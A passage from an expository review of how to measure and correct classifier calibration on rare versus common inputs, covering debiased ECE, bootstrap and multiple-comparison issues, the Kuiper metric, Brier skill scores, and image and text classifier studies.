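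A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so if a significant result disappears, that is weak evidence that the two groups are equally well calibrated. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a million artificial cases with known probabilities. With perfectly calibrated scores, ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the test data than on all of it. With badly miscalibrated scores, sample size had a small effect compared with the real error. Sample size hardly affected a measure based on the Brier score. That measure compares the Brier score before and after a recalibration fitted to separate data, so chance patterns in the test cases can't affect the recalibration.

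Equal sample sizes don't remove all of the bias in ECE, because the bias also depends on confidence. With 200 calibrated answers in ten bins, ECE is about 0.05 if the confidences are near 0.9 but about 0.09 if they are near 0.6. A classifier that is rightly less confident on rare inputs would still look worse calibrated on them.

Simulation takes both size and confidence into account:

1. Keep each case's confidence and stratum.
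2. Draw a new result for each case, with the confidence as the probability that the answer is right.
3. Calculate the ECE of each stratum with the original bins.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

If a stratum's observed ECE is higher than 95% of the values simulated under perfect calibration, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluation protocol of Lin and colleagues requires such a calibrated baseline. The baseline can be used to test whether a stratum is miscalibrated, but not whether two strata are equally miscalibrated. Subtracting the average simulated ECE from the observed one would overcorrect a large error, because taking absolute values adds almost no upward bias when errors are far from zero.

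Squared errors are easier to correct. If an estimate has a standard error σ, its expected square is e² + σ², so we can subtract an estimate of σ². For a bin of n cases with mean confidence s and a share f of right answers, the corrected squared error is

(s − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines this correction with a search for a suitable number of bins, each with at least ten cases. It argues that a measure used to compare groups should have the same expected value at any test sample size. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) include a debiased measure of this kind in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing subgroups of medical images, and consider ECE unsuitable for such comparisons.

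For absolute errors, Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested four corrections. The one that removed the most bias shrinks the whole curve of observed errors by a single factor. The factor is set so that the expected average of the shrunken errors, after adding back noise and folding, equals the observed average. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models and one common way of fitting the curve, this correction reduced the average error from 0.0245 to 0.0083, leaving about a third of the false error. For the heart attack model, it reduced the figure for 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the corrected figure of 0.0039 for the full pool. For a poorly calibrated model, it overcorrected slightly, giving 0.0144 with 500 patients and 0.0158 with 32,000.

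The type of bin usually matters less than the number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal numbers of cases per bin than with bins of equal width. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, compares the two types across 1,248 combinations of patient group and prediction task. The mean ECE was 0.069 with equal widths and 0.076 with equal numbers, and the rankings from the two types had a correlation of 0.96. The error of the worst bin averaged 0.341. *KAISEN* interprets this as evidence that the probabilities are badly wrong in part of their range, but some of the error may be noise, because the worst of ten bins is often one with few cases.

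### An interval for the difference

If the question is whether a classifier is overconfident on rare inputs, the signed calibration gap avoids folding altogether. It takes no absolute value, so chance errors in the two directions cancel on average. In the 10,000-case example, where every confidence is 0.90, the gap's standard error is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / cases). This gives:

| | Calibration gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
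|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | −0.01 | 0.003 | −0.016 to −0.004 |
| Rare inputs | +0.49 | 0.035 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The interval for the difference is barely wider than the one for rare inputs, so adding common inputs would hardly improve the comparison. A gap of 0.49 is easy to detect, but smaller gaps require more cases. If the confidence is 0.90 and the true accuracy is 0.85, a stratum needs about 300 cases for an 80% chance of showing a gap significantly different from zero.

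When confidences vary or the measure is more complicated, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw cases with replacement from each stratum, calculate the difference, repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works well for the signed gap. For ECE, each bootstrap sample adds noise, and taking absolute values turns that noise into extra error. This shifts the interval upwards, so it almost never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying a bias correction within each bootstrap sample, because some of their corrections can return exactly zero. They have not yet tested how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

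Cases that share an outcome should be resampled together. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, all predictions within an attempt at a question concerned the same final answer. Resampling whole attempts gave an interval of ±0.032, while treating the predictions as independent gave ±0.027. Several photographs of one patient should also be resampled together. An analyst who fitted a recalibration curve to part of the data should refit it for each bootstrap sample, since the original fit also depended on chance.

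Sutariya and Petersen use a permutation test to check differences between groups. They shuffle the group labels many times, recalculate the difference each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one. They divide each difference by its standard error, which helps keep the test valid when some groups are noisier than others.

### The worst of many strata

An analyst who tests ten strata at the 5% level has a good chance of at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits that chance to 5%. It compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on, and flags strata until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *KAISEN* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest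 p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, then flags the k strata with the smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 and the rest exceed 0.05, Holm–Bonferroni flags one stratum and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

Running fewer tests allows a weaker correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing 20 strata in pairs takes 190 tests, but comparing each with a complementary group takes 20. For groups defined by several attributes, Sutariya and Petersen choose a complement that differs in all of them, so they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out older women and younger men, and a difference could be due to sex, age or the combination.

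Reporting only the worst stratum adds another bias, because the worst result is usually partly due to chance. Ten perfectly calibrated strata of 200 cases each, with ten bins per stratum and confidences near 0.9, would have an average ECE of about 0.05, and the worst would typically be around 0.07. As Lin and colleagues point out, the highest stratum ECE is the maximum of estimates that are already too high, and the bias is greatest in the smallest strata. The worst stratum's ECE shouldn't be compared directly with the pooled ECE.

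Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six summaries of how performance varies between groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 0.8, so the true variance between groups was zero. Chance alone gives the measured accuracies a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance removes this bias.

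The bootstrap brings the bias back. Each bootstrap sample contains the chance differences of the original data plus a similar amount from resampling, so the variance due to noise nearly doubles. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both amounts. They checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance:

| Groups in the simulation | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
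|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Different sizes, same accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different accuracies | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different accuracies | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The choice also mattered on census data, where a classifier that predicted who earned over $50,000 seemed to find high earners at clearly different rates across racial and age groups. But the double-corrected intervals for these differences included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference.

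Many analysts drop the smallest groups because their estimates are noisy. Lum and colleagues object that this can exclude people who are already marginalised. In a study of rare inputs, it can also remove the cases being studied. Lin and colleagues dropped steps with fewer than 30 cases, and acknowledge that this leaves no information about those steps. The last of them had 15 cases, in which the model's average predicted chance of success was 45% and it succeeded twice. A 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 38%. The interval is too wide to establish the size of the gap, but all of it is below 45%. Reporting it would have kept this evidence without overstating it.

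### A calibration measure without bins

The signed gap can miss errors because overconfidence at one confidence level may cancel underconfidence at another. ECE detects such errors but requires bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, recommend a cumulative measure, the Kuiper metric, that needs no bins. To calculate it, sort the n cases by confidence and keep a running total of right answers minus confidence, divided by n:

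C_j = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − s_i), summed over the first j cases,

where s_i is the confidence of case i and y_i is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With C_0 = 0, the metric is the highest value of C minus the lowest. Here is the calculation for five answers:

| Confidence | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Difference | Running total divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.18 |
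| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | −0.10 |

The metric is 0.18 − (−0.12) = 0.30. It comes from the third and fourth answers, whose differences add up to −1.5, or −0.30 after division by 5. In general, the metric equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidence. The running total falls steadily across a range where the classifier is overconfident, but moves up and down at random if the classifier is calibrated.

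Because this random walk has known properties, we can calculate how much of the metric to expect from chance. Its standard deviation at the last case is

σ = √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i)) / n,

and a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected Kuiper metric of at most about 1.6σ. For the five answers, σ is 0.19, so chance alone could give an average of up to 0.31. The observed 0.30 is no evidence of miscalibration.

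Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the Kuiper metric of a calibrated classifier approaches zero as the number of cases grows. Noise keeps the binned measures they study above zero, even for a calibrated classifier, if the bins keep narrowing while the number of cases in each stays limited. Wider bins average away the noise but hide errors within each bin. The Kuiper metric is cumulative and uses no bins, so it avoids this trade-off, and nobody can improve a result by choosing convenient bins.

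The Kuiper metric still depends on sample size. For confidences of 0.9, its expected value under perfect calibration is about 0.034 with 200 cases and 0.005 with 9,800, the same factor of seven as for ECE. A comparison between strata therefore also needs the ratio of the metric to σ, which measures the strength of the evidence for an error rather than its size. In the 10,000-case example, the metric is about 0.49 for rare inputs and 0.01 for common ones, and the ratios are about 23 and 3.3. Even a ratio of 3.3 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although an error of one percentage point may not matter.

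### Weighting many subpopulations by their noise

A single Kuiper metric for the whole test set is still subject to cancellation between strata at equal confidence. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, extend it to many subpopulations. They calculate the metric D_k for each subpopulation k and for the whole test set (k = 0), weight each result by its signal-to-noise ratio and take the largest:

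M = max over k of D_k × σ_0/σ_k.

The factor σ_0/σ_k is 1 for the whole test set and smaller for small subpopulations, whose results are noisier. If the confidences are similar, the factor is roughly the square root of the subpopulation's share of the cases.

To test whether the weights are necessary, Guy and colleagues removed them and took the largest unweighted D_k. They used survey data from California households to predict who owned a tablet computer, and a charity's records to predict who were "star donors". An algorithm formed up to 1,000 subpopulations, each with at least ten cases, by repeatedly splitting the test cases on randomly chosen variables. The table shows results for boosted decision trees before and after isotonic recalibration. The last column gives the largest unweighted D_k that chance alone would produce on average.

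| Data | Whole test set | Weighted maximum | Unweighted maximum | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County, before | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.419 | 0.197 |
| Orange County, after | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.377 | 0.209 |
| All of California, before | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.407 | 0.204 |
| All of California, after | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.535 | 0.186 |
| Star donors, before | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.394 | 0.236 |
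| Star donors, after | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.419 | 0.236 |

Recalibration greatly improved the overall metric and the weighted maximum in all three cases. The unweighted maximum barely changed in Orange County and got worse in the other two. Guy and colleagues call the unweighted maximum completely useless because it mostly picks up noise from the smallest subpopulations. The results support that judgement for a search through 1,000 groups, some with only ten cases, but they don't show that an unweighted score is useless for two strata of reasonable size.

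The weighted metric is also a maximum, so chance inflates it. In one Orange County run, the largest ratio of D_k to σ_k after recalibration was 4.5. The largest ratio among 1,000 independent calibrated groups would typically reach about 3.7. The remaining miscalibration is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than if 4.5 had come from a single group, where the expected ratio under calibration is 1.6.

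The main drawback for rare inputs is that the weights can hide a severe error in a small stratum. In the 10,000-case example, the rare stratum contributes 0.49 × √0.02, or about 0.07. This is the largest value, so the metric correctly identifies the rare stratum as the problem. But a reader who saw only M = 0.07 would not guess that confidence there was too high by 0.49. If the classifier were also overconfident by 0.10 on common inputs, the whole test set would contribute 0.108, and the metric would no longer point to the rare stratum. Guy and colleagues acknowledge this effect and recommend the metric mainly for classifiers that are already fairly well calibrated.

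### Separating calibration from difficulty

Once noise is an unlikely explanation, a higher Brier score on rare inputs may still mean only that they are harder. To find out, we can split each stratum's score into calibration and refinement. In the 10,000-case example:

| | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 0.0820 | 0.0001 | 0.0819 |
| Rare inputs | 0.4820 | 0.2401 | 0.2419 |
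| Difference | 0.4000 | 0.2400 | 0.1600 |

Calibration accounts for 0.24 of the 0.40 difference, or 60%. Replacing 0.90 with 0.41 on the rare inputs would remove the 0.24 but leave the remaining 0.16, which is refinement. Noise contributes little, because the correction for squared errors lowers the rare stratum's calibration term only from 0.2401 to 0.2389. The correction would matter more if the 200 cases were spread over many bins.

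If rare inputs were only harder, the classifier's confidence would still match its accuracy on them. Suppose it had a confidence of 0.60 on rare inputs and got 60% right, and had a confidence of 0.90 on common inputs and got 90% right. Its Brier scores would be 0.24 and 0.09, so it would score much worse on rare inputs despite being calibrated on both. Another way to control for difficulty is to compare accuracy on rare and common inputs that have the same confidence.

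Refinement is an imperfect measure of difficulty because f(1 − f) is highest when half of the answers are right. If the classifier got only 10% of the rare inputs right, the refinement term would fall to 0.09, close to the value for common inputs, so accuracy should be reported alongside the split.

A low score can also be misleading. Suppose an event happens in 1% of cases and a classifier always gives it a probability of 5%. That probability is five times too high, yet the Brier score is only (0.05 − 0.01)² + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0115. A calibrated forecast for an event that happens half the time scores 0.25, which is much worse. The classifier's score is low because the event is rare, and even a large relative error in a small probability gives a small squared difference.

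### Scoring each stratum against its own base rate

A skill score adjusts for how common the event is (its base rate) by comparing a forecast with a simple reference, usually a constant forecast at the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the reference has a skill of 0, and anything worse than the reference has a negative skill. For the constant 5% forecast, the reference scores 0.0099, so the skill is 1 − 0.0115/0.0099 = −0.16. A forecast with a Brier score of 0.20 for an event that happens half the time has a skill of +0.20, although its Brier score is far higher.

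Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use a three-part split that shows where skill comes from:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Discrimination is how much better than that constant the forecast would score after recalibration, so refinement equals uncertainty minus discrimination. Skill is therefore (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty, and a forecast beats the base rate only if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. In the 10,000-case example, 41% of the answers on rare inputs are right, which is the base rate for that group. The confidence never varies, so discrimination is zero and skill is −0.2401/0.2419, or −0.99. On common inputs, skill is about −0.001.

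A skill score's reference forecast has to match the stratum. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the best forecast is each island's usual climate. If a warm day has a 90% chance on one island and a 10% chance on the other, and forecasters always state those figures, their Brier score is 0.09 on both islands. Their skill is zero because each island's own base rate gets the same score. If an analyst pools equal numbers of days from both islands, the base rate becomes 50%, the reference scores 0.25, and the forecasts appear to have a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. In Hamill and Juras's simulations, this apparent skill grew as the two climates became more different.

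Whether such skill is false depends on the question. Everyone on the islands knows the local climate, so a forecast that only repeats it shows no skill. But a classifier that lowers its confidence on rare inputs provides useful information. If it gave every common input a confidence of 0.91 and every rare one 0.41, the pooled Brier score would be 0.0851 and the pooled skill 0.05, with zero skill within each stratum. The pooled skill would come entirely from the difference in confidence between strata, because confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either stratum.

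Pooling can also give one stratum most of the influence. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras scored yes-or-no forecasts for two islands on a scale where chance forecasts get 0 and perfect forecasts get 1. Forecasts for one island were useless and scored about 0, while those for the other scored 0.53. Both islands had the same number of days, so the average was about 0.27. The pooled score was 0.50 because the event was much more common on the second island, which supplied over 98% of the correctly forecast events. For 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States, the pooled score was about 0.415. The average score was only about 0.28 across six groups of places, divided by how often they got more than 5 mm of rain in a day.

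Hamill and Juras therefore recommend calculating skill separately for each stratum. If a single figure is necessary, they suggest averaging the stratum skills weighted by size, but this again gives small strata little weight. In the 10,000-case example, the average would be −0.02, despite a skill of −0.99 on rare inputs. They also suggest choosing an event with the same base rate everywhere, such as a day warmer than the local median. That works for temperature, but an analyst usually can't redefine a tumour or a right answer this way.

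Differences in base rates affect other measures too. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin lesion classifier, accuracy differed significantly between patient subgroups, but AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, did not. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each subgroup.

Skill scores are unreliable in small strata because the base rate is an estimate. If an analyst calculates it from the same cases used for testing, the reference fits those cases too well and the classifier's skill looks too low. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the base rate from independent data where possible. With 50 rare inputs and an event that happens 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that the event never occurs. A reference based on those same inputs then scores exactly zero, and the skill score is undefined.

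## Are image and text classifiers worse calibrated on rare inputs?

In the largest study, most image classifiers were right less often on rare inputs than on common inputs given the same confidence. The evidence for text classifiers is more limited but suggests the same pattern. However, some recent image models are underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their confidence can match their accuracy better on unusual inputs. Rescaling all of a classifier's scores by one constant usually improves calibration on rare inputs, but a difference between rare and common inputs tends to remain.

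### 504 image classifiers at equal confidence

Xiong and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by proximity, meaning how close they are to their nearest neighbours in a network's features. They then compared the fifth with the highest proximity and the fifth with the lowest. To control for difficulty, they matched images on confidence:

1. Draw 10,000 high-proximity images and pair each with a low-proximity image of similar confidence.
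2. Draw 10,000 low-proximity images and pair each with a high-proximity image in the same way.
3. Discard any pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
4. Compare accuracy between the two sides of the remaining pairs.

The result is the bias index:

bias index = accuracy on matched high-proximity images − accuracy on matched low-proximity images.

Mean confidence is about the same on common and rare images, so the index is the difference between the two calibration gaps. Suppose the mean confidence is 0.80 and the classifier gets 84% of the common images right and 77% of the rare ones. The gaps are −0.04 and +0.03, and the index is 0.07. If accuracy were 92% and 85%, the index would also be 0.07, although the classifier would be underconfident on both groups. A positive index means that, at the same confidence, the classifier is right less often on rare images than on common ones,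 but it doesn't establish that the classifier is overconfident on the rare ones.

More than 80% of the 504 models had a significant difference at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05/504, or about 0.0001), 72% still did. Some of these differences may be small, since with 20,000 images on each side and an accuracy of 80%, a difference of 0.008 is enough for significance at the 5% level. The test also overstates the evidence somewhat because the two rounds of pairing must reuse many images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so each fifth holds at most 10,000.

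Transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, tended to have a higher bias index than convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches. More accurate models also tended to have a higher index, and many of the less accurate ones were convolutional. But even among the more accurate models, transformers tended to have a higher index. Each network's own features determined which images counted as rare, so the rare images weren't the same for every model.

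The networks became less confident as proximity fell, but their accuracy fell faster. Xiong and colleagues suggest overfitting as a cause. In an example they plot, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on the training images than on the validation images when proximity was low, but only 0.6 points higher when proximity was high. A network that has learned to classify its rare training images correctly may stay confident on new rare images that it gets wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that overfitting and overconfidence both occur at low proximity.

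*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) calls the pattern well documented, but it cites Xiong and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence. It adds a theoretical result on how far outcome frequencies can differ between two proximity groups with similar confidence. The difference comes from chance, calibration error and a change in the distribution of inputs. Calibrating a classifier within small neighbourhoods of similar inputs limits the difference.

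### Calibration error by atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this separately, using a different measure of rarity. They sorted the test cases by atypicality, estimated from Gaussian distributions, and calculated the ECE of each fifth. The table shows the results before any correction. In MNLI, a text task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

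| Classifier and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |
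| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of the error is in the last fifth, so the average over the five groups, 0.033, is not close to the error in any one of them.

Sample size can't explain the trend, because the groups are equally large, with about 5,000 test images in each ImageNet fifth. Confidence affects the noise in ECE, but only slightly here. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 0.011 if its confidences were near 0.9 and 0.018 if they were near 0.6. ResNet152's ECE differs by 0.055 between the most typical and most atypical fifths. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also divided the images by both confidence and atypicality, and found that classifiers were more overconfident on atypical images within the same range of confidence. This agrees with the matched comparison by Xiong and colleagues.

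The trend was less regular when they measured atypicality by distance to the five nearest neighbours. ResNet152's ECE was then 0.035, 0.039, 0.035, 0.057 and 0.099, from the least to the most atypical fifth of inputs. The most atypical fifth still had the largest error.

The same study reports much larger gaps for rare classes, but these are harder to interpret. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far more training images than others. On the fifth of classes with the most training images, a ResNeXt50 classifier had an accuracy of 72% and an ECE of 0.019. On the rarest fifth, its accuracy was 11% and its ECE was 0.324. Grouping by true class splits the data by outcome, which would make even a calibrated classifier look overconfident on rare classes. The test set also contains equal numbers of every class, so a network that has correctly learned from the training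 set that a class is rare will give it too little probability. This is a real error on the test set's mix of classes, but it is a different problem from miscalibration on unfamiliar-looking images.

For text, they also tested Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, by asking it to classify passages and reading its confidence from the probabilities of the possible answers. They divided the passages into quarters by the likelihood of the prompt:

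| Task | Most typical quarter | Second | Third | Most atypical quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| News articles by topic | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| Questions by type of answer | 0.139 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.207 |

Calibration error rises clearly only on the film reviews. On news, the model was badly calibrated throughout. The accuracies on the question task are all multiples of 1/125, so each quarter probably had 125 questions. With so few questions, even a calibrated model with confidences near 0.7 would show an ECE of about 0.10, so the differences between quarters mean little.

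### A theorem about logistic regression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple setting. Each input x is a list of d independent features with a standard normal distribution, and the true probability of the event is

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(β · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Ordinary logistic regression estimates the coefficients β from n examples. Atypicality is ‖x‖²/2, so an input is atypical if it lies far from the centre. The theorem applies when the true coefficients are small, n is large, and the number of features d is a small fixed fraction of n. If we sort inputs from least to most atypical and split them into equal groups, the average calibration gap is never negative and increases from each group to the next.

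The reason is that logistic regression tends to overestimate its coefficients when the number of features is not negligible compared with the number of examples. Suppose this makes every stated log-odds 25% too large:

| Stated log-odds | Stated probability | True probability | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

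The log-odds grow in proportion to distance from the centre in a given direction, so the gap grows at first, then shrinks as both probabilities approach 1. The proof needs small coefficients because it uses the range of log-odds between −1 and 1, where confidence is at most 0.73. Confident image classifiers often produce log-odds well outside that range.

The theorem also describes a different mechanism from the one in the image experiments. In its setting, atypical inputs have larger gaps because they receive higher confidence, whereas image classifiers give rare inputs lower confidence. The bias index compares images with equal confidence, and it would be about zero in the theorem's setting because the proof treats accuracy at a given confidence as the same at every distance from the centre. The theorem shows that overconfidence can grow with rarity even when a model has exactly the right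 form, but it doesn't explain why equally confident answers are less accurate on rare images.

It also doesn't show how large the increase is. With 1,000 features, the average distance from the centre is only about 6% greater in the most atypical fifth of inputs than in the most typical fifth.

### Shifted images and underconfident models

Older research compares ordinary test data with data from a changed source. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) examined how uncertainty estimates, including those from groups of networks (ensembles), degrade under several kinds of shift in the data. Later studies repeatedly found that accuracy and calibration got worse as images became more corrupted.

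*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older designs and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of only 0.038.

The next test applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the images at five levels of severity. The older models became less accurate and worse calibrated at each level. The newer ones also became less accurate, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a second collection of photographs in the same categories, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

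In both generations, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. An older model that starts out overconfident becomes more so, while a model that starts out underconfident moves towards calibration. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. Its underconfidence is consistent with a positive bias index, which measures only the difference between two groups, but it contradicts the claim that classifiers are always overconfident on unusual inputs.

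ImageNet-A, one of the hardest tests, consists of photographs selected because an earlier ResNet had misclassified them. This is a split by outcome, so networks similar to that ResNet are bound to look overconfident on it. The artificial corruptions don't have this problem, because nobody chose the images by whether a classifier got them right. But a shifted test set is only a rough substitute for a group of rare inputs.

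The results also didn't fully carry over to medical images. On four datasets, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. A model's over- or underconfidence on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on other data.

### Does one correction work for every stratum?

Temperature scaling uses one constant for every input, so it can't suit both rare and common inputs if the rare ones need a larger reduction in confidence. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate constant for each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed larger constants.

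Their own correction makes the constant depend on atypicality and adds an adjustment for each class:

new log-probability of class y = φ(a) × old log-probability + S_y, up to normalisation,

where a is the input's atypicality, φ is a quadratic function and S_y is the adjustment for class y. A classifier with 1,000 categories needs 1,003 fitted numbers. The table gives the ECE after each correction for the same classifiers as before:

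| Classifier and data | Typical fifth, one temperature | Typical fifth, atypicality-aware | Atypical fifth, one temperature | Atypical fifth, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
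| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

The single temperature reduced the calibration error on the atypical fifth for every classifier, often by half or more. But for every classifier except ResNet18, the error there was still at least twice that on the typical fifth. The correction also increased the error on the typical fifth for four of the six classifiers. ResNet18's rose from 0.017 to 0.031, probably because a temperature chosen for the whole test set lowered confidence too far on images where it was already about right.

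The atypicality-aware correction usually did better than a single temperature, but its advantage depended on how atypicality was measured. With nearest-neighbour distances, the two performed about equally on the most atypical fifth of inputs. The error for ResNet152 was 0.036 with a single temperature and 0.037 with the atypicality-aware correction, and for ResNet50 it was 0.039 and 0.038. These tests also used the same measure of atypicality to make the correction and to form the groups. A harder test would form the groups with an independent measure.

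For the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, the correction reduced ECE from 0.324 to 0.082, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.230. Accuracy on those classes rose from 11% to 32%, but accuracy on the most common fifth of classes fell from 72% to 63%. Much of this improvement may come from the class adjustments. The researchers fitted them on data with equal numbers of examples from each class, so the adjustments could account for the rare classes being more common than in training.

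A case study of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions tested whether the correction helps groups without using information about group membership. A single temperature and a separate temperature for each range of skin tones gave nearly the same results. The atypicality-aware correction improved accuracy and ECE in every group without using skin tone. Its worst group had an ECE of 0.072, close to the 0.062 of the best group under the other two methods. However, some groups were small. In a group of 555 images with confidences near 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.05, so much of the remaining error could be noise.

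Xiong and colleagues found that temperature scaling left the bias index largely unchanged across their 504 models. Their alternative, ProCal, estimates the chance that an answer is right from its confidence and proximity together. One version compares how often right and wrong answers occur at each combination of the two. A simpler version sorts cases into cells by confidence and proximity and moves each confidence halfway towards matching the accuracy of its cell:

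new confidence = old confidence + 0.5 × (accuracy in cell − mean confidence in cell).

Moving only halfway limits the damage when a cell has few cases and its accuracy is uncertain.

One experiment fitted the corrections on ImageNet photographs and applied them to 50,000 sketches of the same categories. PIECE is the version of ECE that stops errors at different levels of proximity from cancelling out. "Isotonic" is a multi-class form of isotonic recalibration.

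| First correction | ECE | PIECE | ECE after adding ProCal | PIECE after adding ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| One temperature | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Isotonic | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.027 |

Isotonic recalibration made the classifier almost perfectly calibrated on sketches as measured by ECE, and adding ProCal made its ECE worse. But adding ProCal improved calibration as measured by PIECE. The two metrics disagree because isotonic recalibration's low ECE came from errors on common and rare inputs that cancelled out.

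*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) objects that reducing proximity bias doesn't guarantee better overall calibration. The isotonic row is an example. Another is a classifier that is overconfident by 0.10 on every input, which has no proximity bias but is still badly calibrated. The objection matters to someone who wants a low ECE over the whole test set, but an overall ECE of 0.003 is little help to someone relying on an answer about an unusual sketch.

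Small improvements in PIECE should be interpreted cautiously. Xiong and colleagues calculate it from 150 cells, so 50,000 cases give about 333 per cell. With cells of that size, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.9 would still have a PIECE of about 0.013 by chance. On 50,000 photographs of plants and animals, adding ProCal to temperature scaling reduced PIECE from 0.023 to 0.014, after which there may have been almost no real error left to remove.

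### Corrections that meet new conditions

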